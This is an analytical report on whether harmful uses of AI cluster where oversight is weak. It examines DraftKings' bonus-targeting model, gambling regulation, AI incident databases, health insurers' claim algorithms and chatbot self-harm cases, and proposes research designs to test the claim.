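Online gambling companies in the United States, like payday lenders, need a licence from each state where they operate. State regulators investigate the owners, check that games are fair and can suspend a company that breaks the rules. Gambling therefore has much stronger oversight than supplements or crypto in most respects, but few of its rules deal with AI. Maine has no rules on AI in gambling, and its draft code for online casinos would not add any (Tupikova, 2026, *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*). Paul Brodeur, a Massachusetts gaming commissioner, said his state was one of the few, perhaps the only one, whose gambling regulations mention AI (方, 2026, *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估*). Those regulations bar sportsbooks from basing offers on an AI system that they know, or should expect, will make the platform more addictive.

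Other protections for customers are also uneven. The National Council on Problem Gambling, a non-profit, found that states met an average of only 32 of its 82 standards for protecting players, according to Front Office Sports. A policy brief from University of Michigan STPP (2026) criticises rules that rely on informing customers about responsible gambling, because these rules ignore how much more power the company has than the customer.

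On the six-item scorecard, AI-targeted gambling promotions in the United States provisionally score 1 for approval, since a company needs a licence but can usually introduce a new marketing model without further approval. For AI-specific rules, they score 0 in Maine and 2, at least on paper, for sports betting in Massachusetts. The number of inspectors per firm is harder to score. A single investigator would be enough for the top score in a state that licenses only a dozen or so online operators, but the right score for this use is 0 if the state's investigators check games and finances and never look at marketing models.

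### Where the revenue comes from

Americans bet nearly $167 billion on sports in 2025 and lost nearly $17 billion of it, or about 10 cents of every dollar, 方 reports. A small share of customers accounts for most of these losses. An opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an unnamed study in which 5 percent of sports gamblers generated 86 percent of the industry's revenue. The same two figures appear in British research by the University of Liverpool and the National Centre for Social Research, which analysed about 140,000 online accounts from 2018 and 2019.

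The British figure makes revenue look somewhat more concentrated than losses are. A bookmaker's revenue is what losing customers lose minus what winning customers win, so winnings reduce the total but not the amount that the heaviest losers contribute. The figure also describes accounts rather than people with an addiction, and some heavy losers can easily afford their losses.

A Gemini Research study for the state of Connecticut used a survey to identify people with gambling problems and asked respondents how much they spent. People with gambling problems made up less than 2 percent of adults but accounted for about half of the spending on sports betting. This estimate relies on respondents remembering their spending correctly and on a small number of problem gamblers in the sample. Even if the true share were half as large, a sportsbook that lost all its problem gamblers would lose about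 a quarter of its revenue, which gives it a strong financial reason not to look for them thoroughly.

### The DraftKings model

DraftKings is one of the largest sports betting companies in the United States and runs online casinos in the few states that allow them. On September 19, 2026, the *New York Times* published an investigation of DraftKings' marketing, based on interviews with about 40 former employees and on internal research documents and messages. The investigation described a 2023 model that ranked online casino players by how much they were expected to lose per promotion. *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the company steered bonuses towards the players with the highest scores.

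Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026), a commentary highly critical of the industry, quotes the investigation's account of how the model worked. Data scientists trained it on past records, and a data analyst named Jayden Butts tested it on real customers. Each week the model calculated a score from a customer's recent activity. Employees called this score "elasticity", the economists' term for how strongly demand responds to a change in price. Customers with below-average scores were "inelastic" and would get fewer incentives. Butts said the aim was to find customers who would bring in more than their bonuses cost, and then "open the floodgates".

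Online casino games bring in a third of DraftKings' revenue, although the company can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it operates. Losses on these games are also easier to predict than losses on sports bets, because a skilled sports bettor may win over time but nobody can beat a slot machine in the long run. A model that predicts how much someone will stake on slots therefore also predicts their losses.

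Two other former employees told the *Times* they had warned that this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and had been told not to add protections. Another team had built a model to predict which customers might develop a gambling problem. Jake Shannin, a member of the team, said that even simple rules could predict who would need help better than guessing. The team was due to present the model to company officials in early 2025, but the meeting was cancelled on the day. Two former employees said that DraftKings had shelved two other attempts to build something similar.

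Lori Kalani, DraftKings' chief responsible gambling officer, told the *Times* that the company's leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling. She said the approach "wasn't evidence-based" and that the existing system was better. Outsiders cannot check her claim because nobody has published the model's accuracy, and doing better than guessing is a low standard. But if the former employees are right, DraftKings tested its promotion model on real customers and never did the same with the harm model.

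In April 2024 the chief executive, Jason Robins, had told Fortune (2024) that "We're not using AI in that way", in response to the concern that a betting company's AI could learn the language of addiction. He said the company used AI mainly for chatbots, writing code and similar tasks. The *Times* account dates the casino model to the year before. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since Robins may not have thought of a marketing score as AI.

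Other gambling companies use customer data this way. The day after the *Times* investigation, CBS News quoted a former employee of FanDuel, DraftKings' main rival, who said FanDuel used its data to target customers taking a break from gambling. Joe Maloney, president of the industry's Sports Betting Alliance, replied that problem gamblers are rare and that FanDuel lets customers set their own limits on bets and deposits. Casinos were buying similar predictions years earlier. Axios' *Casinos are using AI for even greater advantage* (2019) describes a startup, IKASI, whose software predicted which customers would spend or lose heavily, so casinos could offer them the right incentives to keep playing.

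### How an uplift model chooses customers

DraftKings has not published its formula, but the descriptions fit an uplift model. This is a model that predicts how much an offer will change a person's behaviour, compared with making no offer. For a gambling bonus,

uplift = E(L | bonus) − E(L | no bonus)

where L is the amount of their own money that a customer loses over some period, and E is the average for customers with a similar record. The company profits from sending the bonus if the uplift is greater than the cost of the bonus.

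The two customers below are invented. The bonus costs the company $20.

| Invented figures for one month | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the bonus | $400 | $100 |
| Loss with the bonus | $400 | $250 |
| Uplift | $0 | $150 |
| Company's gain from sending the bonus | −$20 | +$130 |

Customer A loses more in total, but a bonus for A is wasted money. A company that ranks customers by uplift will send the bonus to B, who would have lost only $100 without it. In a casino game where the house keeps an average of 5 percent of stakes, B's extra loss of $150 requires about $3,000 in additional bets.

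No one can observe the same customer with and without a bonus in the same month, so the reliable way to estimate uplift is to give the bonus to a random half of a group of similar customers and compare the two halves. Past records are less reliable if the company gave bonuses mainly to its keenest gamblers, because those customers would have lost a lot anyway and the bonus would seem to have caused their losses.

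Such a model could give addicted gamblers high scores even if nobody designed it to find them, because people who have trouble stopping may well respond more strongly to a free bet than people who gamble for fun. No published data compare elasticity scores with signs of addiction. DraftKings could check whether customers with high scores were more likely than others to later ask the company to block their accounts. If it kept records of random trials, it could also measure how much its bonuses raise the losses of customers who already show signs of harm. A regulator could ask for both results without needing the model itself.

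A company could also use one model to predict uplift and another to predict risk of harm, and withhold bonuses from anyone at high risk, whatever their uplift. PrizePicks, a fantasy sports company, already does something like this. One of its executives told InGame that the company stops marketing directly to players who reach a certain internal risk score and treats them much as if they had excluded themselves. DraftKings could have used Shannin's model for the same purpose.

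### Denials and investigations

DraftKings denies that its marketing is unfair or improperly targets customers, 方 reports. Kalani told the *Times* that the company's tools are no different from those other businesses use to attract customers. Some of the company's critics agree that the practice is widespread. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants to ban all advertising based on personal data, treats the practice as one example of such advertising in *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising* (Nishar, 2026). Brodeur also said the technology is common in consumer retail.

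They are right about the technique. Marketers in banking and telecommunications used uplift models long before 2023, and before the gambling industry did, which counts against the idea that new uses of AI begin in weakly governed sectors. This ordinary marketing tool does harm in gambling because a customer who responds to a bonus usually just loses more money, whereas a shopper who responds to a supermarket coupon gets more groceries.

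The industry responds that customers are paying for entertainment. Kalani spoke of customers "betting within their means" and for fun. This defence is reasonable for most customers, many of whom lose no more than they would spend on a night out. But a company can't apply it to a particular person without knowing whether that person can afford the losses, and DraftKings chose not to use models that might have helped it find out.

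Three Democratic members of Congress asked DraftKings about its use of AI and its programme for favoured customers, known as VIPs. The company answered that it does not target likely losers, but it withheld figures on losses and revenue, according to Tupikova (2026), in *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*. A company could truthfully say that it doesn't pick people for losing and still send bonuses to those who lose more because of the bonuses. In the example of the two invented customers, Customer A is certain to lose and gets no bonus.

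Soon after the investigation appeared, a customer filed a proposed class action in federal court in Massachusetts. The customer alleges that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then entices them to bet more, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*. For the case to proceed as a class action, the court would have to agree that the customer can represent others. Online gambling companies commonly require customers to accept private arbitration, which may keep such a case from reaching trial.

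State regulators responded to the investigation in different ways:

- Massachusetts told its staff to question DraftKings and to find out how every licensed sportsbook uses AI. It had already commissioned research on AI in gambling from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, in November 2025.
- Maine is monitoring the company's use of AI, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026).
- Louisiana extended DraftKings' permit only until February instead of renewing it, partly because of questions about AI, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Louisiana Gives DraftKings a Four-Month Extension, Not a Renewal*.

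Louisiana's decision shows that a regulator with the power to refuse a permit renewal can get answers about AI without an AI rule. No agency has that power over an anonymous supplement seller. But the regulators acted three years after the model was built, and after journalists had persuaded former employees to talk. The Massachusetts review may also miss the central case, because it covers sportsbooks and the 2023 model was for online casino players. Massachusetts had not legalised online casinos at the time.

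### A reporter who bet like a problem gambler

In the spring of 2026, Jake Pearson, a reporter at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, tested whether DraftKings would stop a customer who was clearly out of control. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes how his bets grew from a cautious $40 to $1,500 on a game. He chased his losses with bigger bets, a classic sign of problem gambling, and once placed 64 bets on tennis in two hours. He also played 500 rounds of blackjack in a weekend, about half of all the bets he placed over ten weeks. He lost $10,000 in total.

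About a week into the test, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night. The next day DraftKings emailed him an invitation to try out for its VIP programme. He also received his first message about responsible gambling after about a week of heavy losses, but it was a legally required message unrelated to how he had been betting. He clicked "I Understand" and kept betting.

The test is good evidence that the company's safeguards failed to stop one customer who behaved in an obviously risky way, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A simple rule that invites anyone who loses more than a certain amount could have produced the same email, and Pearson could not see why he received it. The test also had no comparison account. A better test would use several accounts that lose the same total, some through steady betting and others by chasing losses. If the loss-chasing accounts received more bonuses,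 the company would be responding to the pattern of betting and not just the amount lost.

DraftKings told Alaskan legislators in 2025 that it had real-time alerts to investigate abnormal behaviour (DraftKings, 2025). Either Pearson's betting did not set off these alerts, or they led to no response that he noticed.

### What a British court found

The best-established case of harmful profiling in gambling comes from Britain. In January 2025 the High Court in London ruled against Sky Betting and Gaming in a claim by a recovering gambler who was granted anonymity. The company had used cookies and his betting records to build a profile of him and send him targeted marketing, mostly between 2017 and 2019. It argued that he had consented, but the judge found that his compulsive gambling had impaired his ability to consent freely, so his consent was not legally valid. The marketing was therefore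 unlawful, and so was the profiling, because it served only to support the marketing.

The judge based her ruling on data protection law, which applies to every industry, and did not need a rule about AI or gambling. She also did not need to find that the company had set out to exploit an addict. Under the ruling, a customer's gambling problem can invalidate their consent even if the company has not noticed the problem, which is awkward for gambling companies. However, a single judge made the decision about one man's circumstances, and a higher court can overturn such a decision.

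Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had also investigated Sky Betting and Gaming after a complaint from a campaign group. In September 2024 it reprimanded the company for passing on people's data through advertising cookies before those people could accept or refuse the cookies. The regulator found no evidence that the company had deliberately misused data to target vulnerable gamblers.

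The city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025 under its consumer protection ordinance. It alleges that the companies use customers' data to identify people with gambling problems and then target them with bonuses and VIP treatment. The allegation resembles the *Times* account, but it is only the city's version. If the city obtains internal documents through the lawsuit, they could reveal more about the companies' models than any of the state reviews.

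### Models that detect harm

A gambling company can use the same records to find profitable customers and customers in trouble. To build a detection model, researchers need a group of customers whose condition they know, usually because the customers completed a questionnaire on gambling problems or had themselves excluded from a site. The model learns which patterns of deposits, bets and withdrawals distinguish those with problems from the rest of the group, then uses these patterns to score other customers.

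Fanatics, another American sportsbook, uses a system of this kind called Neccton, developed by the gambling researcher Michael Auer. It combines dozens of behavioural signs into a score, which rises if, for example, a customer often cancels withdrawals or has too little money in the bank to cover a deposit. Employees use the scores to decide which accounts to review first, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling*. The article gives no figures on their accuracy.

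Academic studies do give such figures. Murch and colleagues (2023), in *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec*, tested models on about 9,000 customers of the province's gambling site who had answered a standard questionnaire. The best model scored about 0.84 on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve. This means that, given one random customer with gambling problems and one without, the model would give the first a higher score about 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

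Even a model this good produces many false alarms, because most customers do not have a problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 of a site's 10,000 customers do. If the model flags 75 percent of them and wrongly flags 25 percent of everyone else, the result is

correct flags = 0.75 × 400 = 300

false alarms = 0.25 × 9,600 = 2,400

Only one flagged customer in nine has a gambling problem. Closing all 2,700 accounts would be unfair to most of the customers, but stopping their bonuses would do them little harm. The company would bear most of the cost, since some of the flagged customers are likely to be among those who respond best to promotions. The "wasn't evidence-based" objection is therefore stronger against using a model to close accounts than against using one to decide who gets a free bet.

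Such models have other limits. A company sees only the bets placed with it, so it will miss a customer who spreads losses over four apps. People who agree to answer a questionnaire may differ from those who do not. Even a correct score helps a customer only if an employee acts on it. The former FanDuel employee told CBS that colleagues had said they knew what they should do about problem gamblers but did not want to slow those customers' betting.

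### New limits on offers and losses

New Jersey uses fixed thresholds instead of letting companies choose their own model. In October 2026 it wrote into regulation ten automatic triggers that online operators had previously followed as guidance. A customer who sets one off goes through up to three phases of intervention, according to Tupikova (2026), in *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory*. A regulator can check a fixed threshold much more easily than a risk score, but the same threshold applies to every customer. One trigger is depositing more than $10,000 within a set period. DraftKings says it already follows New Jersey's triggers, yet Pearson lost about $10,000 over ten weeks without the company stopping him. Many people's debts would become unmanageable long before they reached that amount.

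Britain has tried to make operators consider what customers can afford. Since February 2025 online operators have had to check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days. In 2023 the government also proposed using credit data for more detailed financial risk assessments of customers who lose more than £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days. The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, began piloting these assessments in 2024 and put off deciding whether to make them compulsory until it had seen the results. The racing and betting industries object that intrusive checks would push customers to unlicensed offshore sites.

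British operators must also stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm and block them from taking up new bonuses. The rule applies whether the company chose the customer with a model or from a list. Ohio has proposed a narrower rule that would limit when betting apps can send advertisements to people who have switched on responsible gambling tools, according to Pearson (2026), in *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*.

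On October 9, 2026, the Gaming Commission in New York, the country's largest sports betting market, proposed two rules (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). One would require sportsbooks to use thresholds like New Jersey's to identify customers at risk and then check in with them. The other would forbid companies to use AI to customise bonuses or wagers. According to *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers* (Tupikova, 2026), the ban would cover every gambling licensee in the state, not only sportsbooks, but would exclude prediction markets, which take money on sports results without a state gambling licence.

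The rule's effect depends largely on how the final version defines AI. If the definition covers only machine learning, an employee could still write a simple formula that sends bonuses to customers who deposited again soon after a big loss. That formula might pick out many of the same people as the DraftKings model. A definition broad enough to cover such formulas could also stop a company from using a risk score to withhold bonuses from customers in trouble. The commission could avoid both problems by exempting protective uses and banning offers based on predicted losses, however a company makes the prediction.

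Both rules are still proposals, and New York agencies normally have to accept public comments for 60 days after publishing a draft. A leading advocate of stricter regulation has already dismissed the package as "the appearance of reform". The commission's chair, Brian O'Dwyer, said that if the industry does not solve the problem, the commission will, with a solution the industry "may not like".

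## How to test whether harm concentrates where oversight is thin

People who claim that AI harm concentrates where oversight is thin usually cite supplements, crypto, payday lending and gambling, so finding harm in those industries cannot confirm the claim. A fair test would score many uses of AI by how much oversight they get, measure harm in each the same way, and divide that harm by the amount of use. It would also have to include industries that nobody suspected. The four usual industries can at least be used to try out the oversight scoring.

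### The completed scorecard

The scores below cover one use of AI per sector in the United States. They are provisional because no second rater has checked them. A dash means the number is unknown. A question mark means the score is based on what the law allows, since there is no record of what firms typically pay.

| Item | Supplements: AI-made testimonials | Crypto: AI-run investment scams | Payday loans: automated approval | Gambling: AI-targeted promotions |
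|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duty to report harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectors per firm | – | – | – | 0 |
| Penalties relative to revenue | 2? | 2? | 2? | 2? |
| Right to sue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific rules | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 12 |

Crypto gets a 1 for reporting because exchanges must tell the Treasury about suspicious transactions, although scammers report nothing. Payday lenders and casinos file a lot of paperwork with their states, but they have no general duty to report cases where a model led customers further into debt or gambling. Crypto victims can sue, but group lawsuits are difficult because a fraud case usually depends on what the scammer told each person.

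The item on penalties doesn't help this test because all four uses get the same mark. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each fake testimonial, which would ruin most sellers, but only if the agency found them and collected the money.

Oddly, crypto has the highest oversight total of the four sectors and also the largest recorded losses. Strong laws do little against a seller nobody can find, but the total does not reflect this weakness because the number of inspectors is unknown. The ranking is also uncertain, since supplements fall from second place to third if the right to sue is left out.

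Oversight can vary more within a sector than between sectors. The gambling column describes a state such as Maine. The same use would score 7 of 12 in Massachusetts, with its rule on AI and its inquiry into sportsbooks' models. A test should therefore compare uses in particular places, not whole industries.

### What the incident databases count

Researchers who want to count harm across industries usually use two public collections. One is the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose contributors, most of them volunteers, submit news articles, court filings and other documents. Editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says an entry needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The harm also has to be one that probably would not have happened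 in much the same way without the AI. Later articles about the same event go into the existing entry.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles from around the world into events, and language models then sort the AI-related ones into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, so it is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event. By December 5, 2026, the OECD site listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, while AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 by its July cutoff.

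The difference in size is partly due to method. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both collections for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three incidents remained.

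OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* records a whole year of crypto losses, $14 billion, as one entry under financial and insurance services. That figure was Chainalysis's minimum estimate for all crypto scams, with or without AI. Counting entries would treat all of this as one incident, while adding up losses would attribute the full amount to AI. AIID's guide would normally exclude an aggregate claim like this.

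Both collections depend heavily on the news. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm is more likely to enter a database if it is sudden, new and clearly due to AI, if the victim speaks English and has resources, and if the sector is regulated. Slow harms in unregulated sectors are therefore likely to be missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with company filings, finds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

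Incident counts also depend on where individual editors search. AIID added 148 entries in the three months to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton chose to search its local press for older cases. A similar search for cases in payday lending might produce a similar cluster.

Without such a search, the record on predictive models is very thin. Of the 148 entries, 27 concern scams and impersonation, including deepfakes that sold honey-based supplements as Alzheimer's treatments and one that cost an Ontario pensioner nearly $1 million in crypto. Only five concern pricing, employment and profiling, and none of those is about loans or gambling. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists two incidents under *People with gambling disorders*, the Sky Betting and Gaming case and Baltimore's lawsuit against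 DraftKings and FanDuel. AIID's causation test is especially hard to meet here because outsiders seldom know whether a gambler received a bonus because of a model, let alone whether the gambler would have lost the money anyway.

The Sky Betting entry also shows why entry dates are weak evidence of where harm came first. The incident dates from July 2017, but AIID did not add it until more than eight years later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes to estimate such delays and reconstruct when events took place. It also uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. These methods would help only with incidents that someone eventually reports.

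News interest can distort comparisons over time in two opposite ways. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI risks, notes that more attention to AI produces more reports, while familiar harms stop being news. For example, an invented doctor made the news in 2025, but the thousandth one probably won't. The paper suggests that underreporting is by far the larger problem.

### From counts to rates

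The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things that Mengesha and colleagues say should be kept apart:

recorded incidents = E × h × r

Here E is the number of times people or firms use the AI, h is the number of harms per use, and r is the share of harms that get recorded. The claim that harm concentrates where oversight is thin is about h. The figures below are invented and describe a year of automated decisions in two sectors.

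| Invented figures | Closely overseen sector | Thinly overseen sector |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 90 | 30 |
| Automated decisions | 30 million | 2 million |
| Recorded incidents per million decisions | 3 | 15 |
| Share of harms recorded | 30% | 5% |
| Estimated harms | 300 | 600 |
| Estimated harms per million decisions | 10 | 300 |

The closely overseen sector has three times as many recorded incidents, but the other sector has five times as many per unit of use. Correcting for unrecorded harm widens that gap to thirty to one. If the recording shares were swapped, so that 5 percent of harm was recorded in the closely overseen sector and 30 percent in the other, the rates would be 60 and 50 respectively, and the ranking would reverse again. This could easily happen if the closely overseen sector scored customers in private and the other advertised with fake doctors in public. Testing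 the claim therefore requires an estimate of r, the share of harm that is recorded, or a method that does not depend on the news, such as a random survey of customers.

There is no census of AI systems, so the usual substitute is the share of firms that use AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7 percent of information companies and 33.9 percent of finance and insurance companies had used AI in the previous two weeks, in the survey that ended on May 3, 2026. The figure was 19.8 percent for all firms and about 14 percent for retailers. If AI were equally harmful wherever firms used it, finance would have about 2.4 times as many incidents per firm as retail. Health care is close to average, at 25.3 percent compared with 25.0 percent for all firms in the period to November 1, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two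 weeks*, a table of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Adoption is also rising quickly, from 17.3 percent of all firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 in the same table. Incidents could therefore rise by about 40 percent over those months with no change in the harm per firm using AI. Longer comparisons are unreliable because the survey's wording has changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the question covered only the production of goods or services until November 2025, when the Census Bureau extended it to any business function. The bureau reworded it again in October 2026.

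The share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. Among firms that used AI, 52 percent used it for sales and marketing. That figure is more relevant to supplements and gambling than the overall adoption rate is, but it is still too broad to show which firms use AI-made presenters or uplift models.

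The survey covers only US businesses with employees, so it misses the worst offenders, such as a TikTok creator working alone, an agency in China or a scam compound in Myanmar. Mengesha and colleagues looked for a trend in deepfake scams but concluded that the available data could not support one, because attackers do not disclose their activity and failed attacks go unreported. Data on licensed companies would be easier to get. A state could require payday lenders to report how many loans a model decided, or casinos to report how many bonuses a model sent.

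### Health insurers

US regulators supervise health insurers much more closely than they do supplement sellers. Insurers need licences, must show that they can pay claims, and must let patients appeal against refusals. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, 84 percent of 93 health insurers said they used AI or machine learning.

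The most prominent case concerns UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, and a model called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 on behalf of patients in private Medicare plans alleges that the company used these estimates to stop paying for nursing care, against the advice of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claims proceed.

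According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time, but that figure cannot show how much the model added to the errors. The health research organisation KFF found that private Medicare insurers overturned 81.7 percent of the refusals of advance approval that patients appealed in 2023, whether or not AI was involved. Patients appealed only about one refusal in nine, and those were probably the strongest cases.

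A Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. This comparison over time suggests that automation contributed to the rise, but the company could have become stricter for other reasons and used automation only to carry that out.

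ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had used an automated system to refuse more than 300,000 payments in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says the system matches codes and uses no AI. If that is correct, the refusals are not an AI incident, although the patients' experience would be the same.

These cases count against the claim that harmful uses appear mainly in thinly overseen industries, but they support a narrower version of it, because oversight of this particular use was thin. As Brennen and colleagues pointed out, no law required insurers to test their models for accuracy. People insured through an employer can usually recover only the cost of the refused care, so F in the deterrence formula is small. Medicare's rule that private plans must consider each patient's circumstances, and cannot rely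 on an algorithm alone, took effect only in 2024.

### Chatbots

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companion chatbots that play a friend or partner, fit the claim even less well. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In January 2026 Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including suicides. A settlement does not decide whether the chatbots caused the harm. The 11 chatbot entries that AIID added in mid-2026 include reports of an 11-year-old exposed to sexual and violent content and of several people who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before attacks.

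The number of such cases has grown, but use has grown faster. Mengesha and colleagues estimated both for the United States. They took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied this share to estimates of how many people use any chatbot. From OpenAI's published tests, they then estimated that the chatbot responded badly about 60 percent of the time in 2024 and 8 percent by late 2025.

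| Estimates for the United States | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Estimated total harm rose while harm per conversation fell by nearly half. The estimate relies on one company's tests of its own product and assumes that other chatbots behave the same way, which is doubtful for companion chatbots designed to agree with users. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they gave a weight of 59 percent to harm per conversation falling as use grew and 10 percent to it rising. The remaining 31 percent was too unclear to classify.

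Whether chatbots refute the claim that harm concentrates where oversight is thin depends on how a researcher classifies them. They are a strong counterexample if classified by industry. Their makers belong to the information sector, one of the sectors that federal AI documents cover most, according to Hung and colleagues. These companies are also rich, famous and easy to sue, unlike the sellers behind fake doctors.

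Classifying AI by use rather than by sector shows a regulatory gap that belongs to no sector. A person who offers therapy needs a licence and a medical device needs clearance, but a company can release a chatbot that millions of people treat as a counsellor without either. The rules for therapists cover only therapists, and whether a product falls under the rules for devices depends mostly on what its maker says it is for. As of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to treat a mental health disorder.

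The second reading is more informative, but researchers who look for missing oversight only after harm has appeared will always find some, so no case could count against the claim. To avoid this, they would have to score the oversight of each use before looking at the harm, and include uses that score low but turn out to be harmless.

Harm per conversation fell before most of the binding rules came into force, which also bears on the causal claim. California's law on companion chatbots, for example, took effect only in January 2026. Lawsuits and bad publicity are the most likely reasons for the improvement, though OpenAI may also have built better models. Because lawsuits are part of oversight, this doesn't prove that firms improve without oversight, but it does suggest that rules written for AI are not always the part of oversight that matters.

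### Designs that could isolate the cause

Researchers could study the effect of oversight by comparing places that changed a rule with places that did not. Health insurance is an unusually good test case. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, not an algorithm, to decide whether care is medically necessary. The law does not cover plans that large employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those. The same insurer often handles claims for both kinds of plan in the same city.

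The invented figures below show wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims, as judged by independent doctors who review a random sample.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, plans under state law | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| California, employer-funded plans | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Other state, plans under state law | 21 | 19 | −2 |
| Other state, employer-funded plans | 21 | 20 | −1 |

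The estimated effect is

(−8 − (−3)) − (−2 − (−1)) = −5 + 1 = −4

In a before-and-after comparison, the rule appears to have prevented eight wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims. Subtracting the change in California's employer-funded plans removes whatever affected all claims in the state, such as new software. Adjusting for the other state's figures then removes any national difference between the two kinds of plan, leaving four per 1,000.

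The estimate could still be too low or too high. An insurer may find it simpler to follow California's rule everywhere, in which case refusals would fall in all four groups and the rule would appear to do nothing. States also tend to pass rules after a scandal, when harm is unusually high and would probably have fallen anyway, which would make the rule look more effective than it is. The design also fails if the rule changes how firms record refusals, so the example uses independent reviewers instead of the insurers' own reports.

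Researchers can also compare people just above and just below a fixed threshold, such as the £150 in net deposits that triggers Britain's financial checks on gamblers. Customers who deposit £155 are probably much like those who deposit £145, so a difference in their later losses would suggest that the check caused it. The comparison would fail if many customers learned about the threshold and stopped just below it.

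### What mortgages and pollution show

Nobody has yet published a study of this kind on how oversight affects harmful AI use in these sectors. Economists have used similar designs for decades to test whether other activities move to where rules are lighter.

The closest parallel is *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), by Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru. Shadow banks are lenders that take no deposits and so escape much of bank regulation. Their share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, while regulators were tightening the rules for banks. The researchers compared places by how heavily the new burdens fell on local banks, using, for example, the capital banks had to build up and the lawsuits they faced over earlier mortgages. Banks lent less where the burden was greater, and shadow banks replaced part of the lost lending.

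To separate the effects of regulation and technology, the researchers then built a model of the mortgage market. It attributes roughly 60 percent of the growth in shadow banks' market share to heavier rules for banks and 30 percent to better technology. These estimates depend more on the model's assumptions than the local comparisons do. Online shadow banks charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other shadow banks, apparently because borrowers would pay for convenience. The study is good evidence that lighter oversight attracts business, but it measured who made the loans, and a loan from a shadow bank is not necessarily harmful.

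Research on pollution has produced more varied results. Greenstone (2002) studied the effects of the US Clean Air Act, which imposed stricter rules on counties with dirty air. Over 15 years, polluting industries in those counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output compared with the same industries in other counties. The national loss was probably smaller, because some of the activity probably moved to the cleaner counties, and this comparison counts each move as both a loss and a gain.

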